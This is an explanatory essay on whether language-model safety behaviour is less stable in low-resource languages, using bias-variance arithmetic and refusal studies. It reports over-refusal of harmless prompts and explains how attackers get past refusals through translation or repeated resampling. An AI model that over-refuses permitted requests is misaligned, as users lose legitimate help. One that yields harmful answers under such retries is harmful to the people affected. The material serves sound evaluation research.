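# Is the alignment of language models less stable, and not only differently centred, in underrepresented languages and cultures?

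## Post-training and where its data is thin

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. In the first phase of building one, pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In the second, post-training, developers use a far smaller set of example answers and judgments to shape how the model behaves towards users. A model's alignment, in the everyday sense of refusing to help with serious harm and expressing the values its developer wants, comes largely from post-training. Most of the post-training data open to inspection is in English and leans towards a few countries, but people use the models around the world. It is therefore uncertain how well the behaviour holds in languages and cultures that the data barely covers.

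Suppose a model refuses a request in English, and a user then makes the same request in Swahili. If the model answers every time, its centre, or average behaviour, has moved. The Swahili behaviour is wrong but steady, so one test is enough to predict it. If the model instead refuses on six of ten identical tries and answers on the other four, the problem is its spread, or the variation around that average, and a developer learns very little from a single test.

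Tests have found something close to each. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili. The prompts were harmless, so the Swahili behaviour was better. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran harmful prompts ten times each in ten languages, including Swahili. Low-resource languages, those with little digital text to train on, had more prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. Whether thin training data explains either pattern depends on what the training consists of.

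### How a model gets its behaviour

Pretraining breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal weights to make the token that came next more probable. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this teaches the model grammar, facts and the ability to write in many registers, but it does not give the model a policy for how to respond. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

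Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same arithmetic as the previous stage, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good answers, which people or other models have written. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), an account of a model for Indian languages, describes using this stage to teach the model to follow a request, call tools, keep up a conversation and reply in the language and script the user wants. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse, through examples in which a polite refusal follows a harmful request.

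Example answers show what is good without showing what is worse. Preference training supplies the comparison. A person, or another model, sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on these judgments. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training fits the scores so that

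P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The language model then writes fresh answers to a stock of prompts, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers for which

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

is high on average. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the fine-tuned model gave it, and β sets the price of drifting away from that starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the fine-tuned model, and, as *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it needs no fresh answers during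 training, which saves work.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gives an example of the whole sequence, with far less data for norms than for language. A team took a small Gemma model that had already been further pretrained on 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English, then applied supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The new data meant to teach particular norms came to roughly 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs, which the team mixed into a larger post-training set.

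Each post-training step acts only on the prompts in its own dataset. In RLHF, this applies to both the reward and the penalty on drift. If a developer's dataset contains no Hausa, the procedure doesn't directly check how the model responds to Hausa requests, and its behaviour there carries over from elsewhere. A reward model trained only on English judgments would have to extrapolate to score a Hausa answer. The gap dates back to the beginnings of the method. In the early work on GPT-3 that *Large Language Models* reviews, the people supplying the judgments were not a representative group and the data was almost entirely English.

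### Poor understanding, missing instruction and the wrong culture

Three different shortages tend to go under the one name of "low-resource".

Where pretraining text is scarce, the model understands poorly and misreads requests or writes muddled replies. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, classifies off-target or incoherent output separately as "deflection". Harmless prompts in African languages produced more of it than the same prompts in English. If a test has only two categories, safe and unsafe, either label is misleading for such a reply, because the model has neither given dangerous help nor declined to give it. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues more generally that safety tests in languages a model hardly knows often confound safety failures with grammatical ones.

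When post-training data is scarce in a language, the model understands the request but hasn't been trained how to behave in that language. *EstLLM* (2026) used an English dataset for preference training of an Estonian model because no Estonian one existed, and another model generated part of its Estonian instruction data. For larger models, scarce post-training data looks like a more likely cause of safety failures than poor understanding of the language. Zhang and colleagues checked whether safe-looking replies from xAI's Grok models in low-resource languages were really failures to understand, and found that such failures were rare. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives the same diagnosis for open-weight models.

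A model given few examples in a language may still learn the intended behaviour in that language, though. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French-English model with balanced pretraining, which its developers fine-tuned on varying mixtures of an English instruction set and its French translation. Fine-tuning on English alone gave the best overall results on English and code, and kept French at a reasonable level. The Estonian team chose its English preference data partly because a Finnish project had found English-only data about as good as an English-Finnish version. These results are encouraging for transfer, but they come from two European languages, French text is abundant, and the French experiment measured benchmark performance, not refusals. They therefore don't show whether transfer would work for Hausa. They do show that counting the examples in a language measures only direct teaching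 and misses what the model has learned through English.

The remaining shortage is cultural, and language is a poor proxy for culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked at which places come up in cultural passages of web text. In Spanish, Spain accounted for 32% of the passages with a location and Mexico for 13%. In Arabic, Egypt accounted for 19% and Morocco for 6%. A Moroccan user writing in Arabic may therefore have plenty of text in their language but little about their country. Similarly, a translated dataset can be in faultless Swahili and contain nothing about East Africa. English data is also skewed towards one country. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports an audit of 21 public post-training datasets, in which 76% of some 29 million region-specific spellings and word choices were American. For safety-preference data the figure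 was 87%. Spelling is a crude sign of whose norms a dataset reflects, but the skew is larger in the data closest to alignment.

An underrepresented context is any language, dialect, culture or topic with few examples in the post-training data, even if it is common in the pretraining data.

### How much culture the open datasets contain

Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs have made the broadest attempt to measure the shortage of cultural content. They used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million items from public datasets by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. An item counted as cultural if it concerned facts and traditions, values and attitudes, norms of interaction, or stereotypes, or if it referred more loosely to such things as food, holidays or currency. The share of cultural items varied greatly.

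| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | Languages | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 80 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 114 | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 64 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 110,000 | 32 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Fine-tuning, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 109 | 68% |
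| PRISM | Preference training, from a multilingual community | 8,010 | 11 | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI | 2.91 million | 103 | 24% |

The "funnel" in the paper's title refers to the drop in the share of cultural content from web text to commonly used post-training datasets. Much of this drop is due to subject matter. Nearly nine-tenths of OpenThoughts, for example, is mathematics, which has little cultural content. But the cultural share also drops within the humanities and arts, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

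Sahu and colleagues write that preference data holds even less culture than fine-tuning data, but their own totals show the opposite, with a cultural share of 18% in UltraFeedback (preference data) and 12% in Dolci (fine-tuning data). Dolci has the higher share in seven of the eleven subject areas, including the humanities, social sciences and law, but 42% of its tagged items are mathematics, against 4% of UltraFeedback's, which lowers its total. The totals are more useful for knowing what a model meets in training, and the shares by subject for knowing how a given subject is treated.

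The comparison with pretraining also has weaknesses. The team tagged whole web documents but only the user's side of post-training items. Long documents have more room for a cultural reference than short prompts, so this method probably exaggerates the fall. On the other hand, the team left code and tool use out of its Dolci sample because they lack cultural content, which makes Dolci look more cultural than it is. The tag is also broad. About 95% of translation requests counted as cultural, though a request to translate a passage teaches a model little about how people in either country think it should behave.

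People also often disagree about the "cultural" label. Three native speakers per language checked a sample, and their agreement on the culture tag (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between the tagger and the human majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Some of this disagreement must be about which type of culture a prompt involves, since annotators had several to choose from. The gap between 65% and 0.8% should hold despite such noisy labels, but the six-point gap between Dolci and UltraFeedback might not.

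The study's most useful result for multilingual training came from adding languages to each dataset one at a time, from the largest down. The share of cultural content levelled off, although the number of different places in the data kept growing. How people had collected the data mattered more, which is why Aya, with its community of volunteer writers, has a much higher cultural share than Dolci at similar language coverage. The places are also unevenly spread. Of the fifty that come up most in CulturaX's cultural content, only one is in Africa and one in South America.

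The figures show that common post-training sets give models few chances to learn about most cultures, but they don't measure whether a model then answers wrongly, erratically or well. Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural data would be enough, or how much of what a model learned in pretraining survives the later stages. Training with the tags attached did, however, raise scores on some cultural benchmarks.

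### What developers disclose

These datasets are all public, but the leading laboratories do not publish their post-training data, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. European law has helped only a little. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the data as multilingual "with strong English coverage". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions Basque, Breton and Korean among the smaller languages. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for Gemini 3 Pro, refers to "a breadth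 of languages". None of them gives a percentage, and because the official template covers the languages of the training data overall, even exact figures would mostly reflect trillions of tokens of web text rather than the post-training data.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which independently grades these summaries, gives none of the three more than a C+ for either transparency or usefulness, while small open developers such as the French company Pleias earn top marks. OpenAI does disclose that it uses models to generate extra training data in areas, including languages, where specialised material is scarce, and it lists safety and instruction following among the purposes. GPT-6 Astra's post-training may therefore include more data in languages with few human-written examples than the open datasets would suggest.

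Smaller projects publish more detail about their fine-tuning data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a model built to serve Indian languages, but 64% of the roughly 15 million examples in one rebuilt fine-tuning stage were in English. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports a base fine-tuning set of about 600,000 examples in ten languages, none of them African, with 53% in English. The developers added translation exercises to reach more languages, but these don't train the model to decide what to refuse.

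Developers rarely publish the exact share of each language, even for pretraining data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 releases of open models and found two that met their standard for reporting language composition. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated pretraining mixtures by having each model generate 100,000 random sequences and counting the languages, and checked the method against the published figures for Llama 2. The estimated share of English was far above its share of Common Crawl, the standard archive of web pages. The method assumes that a model's unprompted output reflects the mix of languages in its pretraining data, and it doesn't estimate the post-training mix.

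Researchers usually infer that the large laboratories' post-training data is sparse in a language, either from open datasets that may not resemble the private ones or from the finished model's behaviour. Inferring it from behaviour risks circular reasoning. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* attributes GPT-5.2's missing Swahili refusals to preference training and adversarial testing conducted mostly in English, but concedes that the mechanism could not be inspected directly. The explanation is plausible, but if odd behaviour in Swahili is the evidence that Swahili data was thin, the same behaviour cannot also show that thin data causes it. Testing the explanation requires a model with open post-training data, or one trained twice with known, different amounts of Swahili.

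## What "less stable" means, as against "differently centred"

An experiment with known amounts of Swahili data would still need a way to tell a displaced centre from a wide spread. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, explains the same distinction in human judgment using teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster well away from the bull's-eye, which is bias, while another's scatter around it with no pattern, which is noise. A team's shots can also be both biased and noisy.

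On a shooting target, bias is a displaced centre and noise is a wide spread. The back of the target shows how widely the holes are scattered, but not where they are relative to the bull's-eye. Similarly, a tester can check whether a model gives the same answer ten times without deciding which answer is right. Checking whether the centre is displaced requires a standard of correct behaviour, and people agree on one much more easily for a request for a bomb recipe than for a question about what adult children owe their parents.

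### Splitting the error into parts

Take one harmful request in one language. Let Y be 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies, and let t be the right outcome, here 1. The centre, μ, is the average of Y over all the circumstances that ought to make no difference. The spread is the variance of Y around μ. Any single miss then has two parts:

Y − t = (μ − t) + (Y − μ).

Squaring this and taking the average removes the cross term, because Y − μ averages to zero. What remains is

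E[(Y − t)²] = (μ − t)² + Var(Y),

or expected squared error = squared bias + variance. In Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

Three circumstances can vary without changing what the model ought to do. The developer could have trained the model with another random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in training, or with the data in another order. The user could have worded the request differently. And the identical prompt could simply have run again, since a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Call these T, W and R. The law of total variance states that the variance of a whole equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance inside the groups. Applying it twice gives

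Var(Y) = Var_T(E[Y|T]) + E_T[Var_W(E[Y|T,W])] + E_T,W[Var_R(Y|T,W)],

which is retraining spread + rewording spread + resampling spread.

A small example shows how the parts add up. Suppose a recipe is equally likely to produce either of two models, and users word the request formally or casually, equally often. The first model always refuses. The second always refuses the formal wording but only refuses the casual one half the time. The centre is 0.875. The two models' averages are 1 and 0.75, so the retraining spread is 0.016. Wording affects only the second model, whose averages are 1 and 0.5, and this adds 0.031. Answers vary across repeated runs in only one of the four combinations of model and wording, which adds 0.063. The total variance is about 0.109. Adding the squared bias of 0.016 gives 0.125, which is the share of harmful answers.

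*How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business review of the book *Noise*, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days, which *Noise* calls occasion noise. Resampling spread is much like occasion noise. Retraining is more like replacing the radiologist. The new one may be stricter overall (level noise), or equally strict overall but find different images suspicious (pattern noise). *Noise* treats both as variation between judges. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures the two separately for language models, as how much the average score varies across seeds and how often retrained models agree on individual inputs. Two retrained models can have the same average score and still disagree on many inputs.

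Published figures for "variance" often cover only part of the sum. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use the equation in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether AI systems fail consistently or erratically. They note that classical statistics estimates bias and variance by retraining, whereas they keep one model fixed and vary the sampling and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Their variance figures therefore leave out any variation between training runs.

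The spread between retrained copies of a model can be large enough to matter for safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning five copies of each base model on each dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though some of that range came from random sampling of the answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes. The rate of harmful answers differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by up to 8 points.

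*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of rewording by altering the questions in standard academic tests without changing the correct answers. The alterations accounted for about half the variance in right and wrong answers for most open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each altered question was run only once, so these shares include some of the variation that comes from asking a model the same question again. In the main comparison, typos and spacing changes lowered each model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points at worst, but paraphrases lowered it by little more than a point for every model except GPT-5. A claim that a model is "sensitive to wording" in some language is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the testers changed.

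How much a model's answers vary between repeated runs also depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in how original its ideas were and 34% of the variance in how many it produced.

### Differences that are not spread

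A cross-language gap is a difference between two centres. GPT-5.2's missing Swahili refusals are such a gap, and would still be one if the model answered consistently within each language. Pooling the languages makes such a gap look like instability. With equal numbers of requests in each language, a model that always refuses in English and never in Swahili has a pooled variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a yes/no outcome, even though the language of the request fully predicts the answer.

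The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse instability with a different centre. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes one model's refusal of unsafe prompts as "largely stable across languages", meaning that its averages are similar. The same model's over-refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Both results describe where the model's behaviour is centred. The test used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so it could not have measured how much responses vary when the same prompt is resampled. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and count translations among the equivalent rewordings that a robust system should handle alike. That is a reasonable requirement for a product,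 but it merges instability with a different centre, and the two need to be separated to find out what thin data does.

Some differences between contexts are also correct. A model asked whether an eighteen-year-old may buy whisky should give different answers for Germany and the United States. The target t in the equation differs between the two countries, so the centre should differ too. Kahneman defines noise as "unwanted variability", which excludes variation that someone has good reason to want. However, a developer may call a difference local adaptation when it is an accident of training. A written statement, made before the test, of what the model should do in each place would make that harder.

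Variation within one context can also be faithful. Suppose 60% of a country's adults approve of some practice, and a model asked to answer as a random adult approves in 60% of its runs. Its answers have a variance of 0.24, but they reproduce a real disagreement. Rewording the question helps distinguish this from erratic behaviour. A model that approves 60% of the time under every wording represents a divided population consistently. If it approves 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, the average is still 60% and the total variance is still 0.24, but 0.09 of it comes from the wording.

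Many value questions have no true answer from which to measure bias, so the equation cannot be completed for them. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes a warning from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments. The variance can still be measured, and Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compare it with the differences between models in a noise-to-signal ratio for value surveys.

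### Why a lower refusal rate looks like instability

For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the average determines the variance. If a model refuses with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time in English and 90% of the time in Javanese. The variance rises from 0.0099 to 0.09, about ninefold. Because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average, this rise is not separate evidence that the model is less stable in Javanese.

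A shift of the centre can by itself make a model's answers vary more. Suppose that on each run the model adds random noise to a fixed score and refuses if the total is above zero. If the noise follows the standard logistic distribution, the fixed score equals the log-odds of refusal, log[p/(1 − p)]. Lowering that score from 4.6 to 2.2 reduces the refusal rate from 99% to 90%. The noise has not changed, but the answers vary more because the score is closer to the threshold.

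Once the refusal rate is below one half, further drops reduce the variance. A model that refuses 1% of harmful requests has the same variance as one that refuses 99%. If safety training fails almost completely in some language, the model will therefore score as highly stable in that language on a measure based on variance alone.

Several published measures have a version of this problem. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance to its maximum. If p falls from 99% to 90% on every task, this score falls from 0.96 to 0.64. Hägele and colleagues report the share of error that comes from variance. In the squared-error version, a single harmful prompt has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the share is p, and failures on that prompt look more erratic as they become rarer. Dividing the standard deviation by the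 average is also unreliable when the average is close to zero, so *Safety for Whom?* leaves out such ratios.

One remedy is to compare languages at equal averages. A tester could pick a set of prompts in each language that the model refuses 90% of the time on average. The total variance would then be the same, and the tester could compare how much of it lies between prompts and how much within them.

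Another remedy is to model the log-odds of refusal, so that the same effect has the same size anywhere on the scale. Suppose that in both English and Javanese, switching from one wording to another moves the log-odds from one unit above the language's average to one unit below it. In English, with an average of 4.6, the refusal rate falls from 99.6% to 97.3%. In Javanese, with an average of 2.2, it falls from 96.1% to 76.9%. In raw percentages, wording appears to matter eight times as much in Javanese, although the underlying sensitivity is identical. Item response theory, which Zhang and colleagues apply to refusals, is one such method. But log-odds are infinite for a prompt that the model refused ten times out of ten, so the analysis has to use information from other prompts.

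These corrections matter more to a developer diagnosing the problem than to the user. The Javanese speaker in this example gets inconsistent answers more often, whatever the cause. But if only the centre has moved, moving it back will also restore consistency, so the developer has only one fault to repair.

### Two models that both refuse 90% of the time

Equal averages can still conceal very different behaviour. Suppose model A always refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and always answers the other ten. Model B refuses every prompt with probability 0.9. Each has a refusal rate of 90% and a total variance of 0.09. Writing pᵢ for the probability of refusing prompt i, the law of total variance gives

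Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

the variance between prompts plus the average variance within them. For A, the pᵢ are ninety ones and ten zeros. Their variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and every term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero. For B, every pᵢ is 0.9, so nothing varies between prompts and the whole 0.09 lies within them. Only B has any resampling spread, since A's variance reflects the fact that it treats different requests differently.

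After ten tries at each prompt, A still fails on the same 10%, but B has given at least one harmful answer on about 65% of all prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The opposite case is a model C that always complies with harmful requests. It has no variance and perfect self-consistency, but its expected squared error is 1, the worst possible.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 90% | 90% | 0% |
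| Variance between prompts | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance within prompts | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Prompts with a harmful answer in ten tries | 10% | about 65% | 100% |
| Harmful answers after a majority vote of three runs | 10% | 2.8% | 100% |

A tester who runs each prompt once cannot tell A from B. A's ten failures recur on every pass, so a developer can study them and train against them. B also fails about ten prompts on the first pass, but only about one of those fails again on the second. B's overall score varies between passes too, with a standard deviation of three points.

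Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, can make the measurement worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against doing so just to get cleaner results. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most likely token. If refusal depended on a single token, B would refuse all 100 prompts and get a perfect score, while users at the normal temperature would still get a harmful answer one time in ten. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer on a true/false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Temperature zero removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

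It is safer to run each prompt several times and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from generating answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging helps a good deal. In multilingual tests, translations of one question are also not independent evidence. On a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, Miller found that treating the translations as independent roughly halved the apparent standard error, from 1.62 points to 0.86.

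An attacker needs only one success and can usually try again. Repeating a refused prompt is useless against A, so the attacker has to find one of the ten prompts that work. Almost any prompt will eventually work against B if it is repeated, and about 88% work at least once in twenty tries. But a defender can also use B's variance. If B produces three answers and follows the majority, its failure rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Majority voting doesn't reduce the failure rate of A or C.

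The same arithmetic applies when a model wrongly refuses harmless requests from ordinary users. Someone using a model like A can learn that it never discusses medicine doses, for example, and look elsewhere. With a model like B, two people may ask the same question on the same day and only one get an answer, and neither can tell that the difference was due to chance.

### How much the answers vary in English

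Real models fall between A and B, and their answers vary even in English, the language that dominates their training. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests in English. Each model answered each prompt twenty times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for 70,080 answers in all. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

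Across the twenty runs, 18.4% of prompts received more than one label for Gemma, and 26% to 28% did for the other three models. This is a broad definition of instability, since one partial answer and nineteen refusals are enough to count. Only 7% to 12% of prompts had fewer than sixteen matching labels out of twenty. When Larsen reduced the labels to safe and unsafe, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% with partial answers counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% with them counted as safe. In twenty runs, model B would change its outcome on about 88% of prompts and model A on none, so these models are much more like A.

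Pooling the temperatures also mixes variation from resampling with the effect of a setting that the developer chooses. At a fixed temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts changed label over five runs. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, although greedy decoding should give the same text every time. Small rounding differences in parallel computation probably explain part of these changes. For Qwen 2.5, all five answers matched exactly on only 18% of prompts.

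Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers on 154 prompts, but on 9 of these Claude gave the answers mixed labels. A second judge agreed with Claude on 89% of the answers both had labelled, and keeping only the answers they agreed on lowered the share of prompts with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions that this filter may remove real variation along with the judges' errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores on 141 safety items, and the judges' differences over particular items for another 16.7%. A judge that reads Hausa less well than English could easily make a stable model look unstable in Hausa.

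The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Of the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search classed as concerning copyright, 89% fell below the sixteen-in-twenty level of agreement, against 22% of hacking requests and none of the fifteen about self-harm. It is debatable whether reciting a passage from a book is harmful, so much of the instability occurred where the rule is unclear. Larsen also found that prompts a model complied with more often were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and interprets this as wavering over borderline requests. That may be right, but the p(1 − p) effect again explains part of the correlation. When a model refuses most prompts nearly every time, a prompt that gets a few more compliant answers necessarily has less agreement among its labels.

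Testing each prompt only once introduced a moderate amount of error. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority of the twenty runs on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of ten answers matched it on 97.8%. Repeated tries are a bigger worry, because at least one of the twenty answers complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need about two tries or fewer in half of those 454 cases.

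Larsen did not test larger models, where the rates may differ. For the models in the study, the figures are a baseline that the rate in another language must exceed to support a claim of lower stability. If a fifth of prompts changed outcome in Swahili, that would be evidence of lower stability only if clearly fewer changed in English with the same model, settings and number of runs, an equally reliable judge, and a similar refusal rate.

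## Why thin data should make behaviour vary, and where the argument can fail

The theoretical case for expecting more spread in Swahili than in English has four steps:

1. Post-training constrains a model's behaviour only on inputs like those in its data, or on inputs that share internal features with them.
2. Many different models fit that data equally well but disagree elsewhere.
3. Accidents of training, such as the order of the examples, decide which of these models the developer ends up with.
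4. The deployed model therefore behaves erratically where the data was thin.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. Accidents of training also matter, though perhaps not those from post-training. The conclusion about erratic behaviour is the weak point, because it is about variation within a single model but is based on differences between models.

### Training changes behaviour it has no examples of

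A feature is a pattern of internal activity that a model uses for many different inputs. If the same feature represents danger in English and in Swahili, as studies of open models' internals suggest some features do, safety training in English will also change the model's behaviour in Swahili.

Training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the examples it covers, sometimes for the worse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that models fine-tuned on ordinary English instructions, with anything related to safety left out, became substantially more harmful in every combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, so the new content seems to have mattered more than the process of fine-tuning itself.

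Training on other data may therefore improve or worsen a model's behaviour in a language with no training examples.

### Many models that fit the same data

The condition in the second step is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. Those models may behave very differently on other data.

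They illustrate this with an epidemic. In its early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Case counts from those weeks can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, growth of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 days and β = 0.6 with D = 2 days equally well. In the standard epidemic model, the first pair implies that about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second about 1.5%. The forecast can depend only on the value of D where the fitting procedure starts.

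Neural networks show the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

But a distribution shift does not always have that effect. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, average accuracy fell almost as far, by 50 points to 25.9%, yet the standard deviation of the copies' scores barely changed, at 0.2 points. The copies did disagree more about individual pictures, with any two giving different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. Part of that increase must come from the lower accuracy, since two copies that are both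 wrong can choose different wrong labels.

The nearest parallels to underrepresented groups of people are in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic risk score for eye pressure, which differed only in their choice among nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The versions did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on others, and how well a version did on the British participants barely predicted how well it did on the others (a rank correlation of 0.135). The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition classifier was weaker. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies than chance would explain for one skin type, but not for the type with the fewest pictures, though with only 109 of those the test could have missed a real effect.

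D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which a model learns the wrong rule because that rule fits the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with another seed would not help, because the marks do predict cancer in the training data. Structural failure therefore shifts the centre of the model's behaviour, whereas underspecification widens the spread across retraining runs. Training on mostly English data could cause either problem in Swahili.

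### Older evidence from models trained only on English

Two studies tested for underspecification across languages before chat models were common. Both used encoders, which label text instead of writing replies.

In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, on English examples alone and tested it in other languages. They did this ten times with different random seeds, each time keeping the saved version with the best English accuracy. The two tasks were sorting news stories by topic (MLDoc) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI). On both, English accuracy varied by no more than 0.9 points across the ten runs, while accuracy in nearly every other language varied much more.

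| Task and language | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points | Range in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, English | 96.8% | 97.7% | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| News topics, French | 63.4% | 78.4% | 15.0 | 0.74 |
| News topics, Japanese | 60.6% | 67.7% | 7.1 | 0.31 |
| Inference, English | 81.9% | 82.8% | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Inference, French | 72.9% | 74.6% | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Inference, Swahili | 47.8% | 50.9% | 3.1 | 0.12 |
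| Inference, Thai | 51.0% | 55.3% | 4.3 | 0.17 |

The 15-point range in French is the most striking result, but French is not a low-resource language, and its range on the inference task was only 1.7 points. Variation evidently depends on the task as well as the language.

The comparison in percentage points also exaggerates the difference, because English accuracy on news topics was close to 100% and had little room to vary. The last column of the table corrects for this by converting the accuracies to log-odds. On news topics, French still varies about twice as much as English and German somewhat more, but the ranges for the other five languages are no wider than the English one. On the inference task, English still has the narrowest range of the fifteen languages after this correction, though Turkish is close, and Swahili's range is about twice as wide as the English one. Keeping the version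 with the best English score probably also narrowed the English range a little. Overall, the study supports the idea that thin data makes accuracy vary more from one retraining to the next, but much less strongly than the 15 points suggest.

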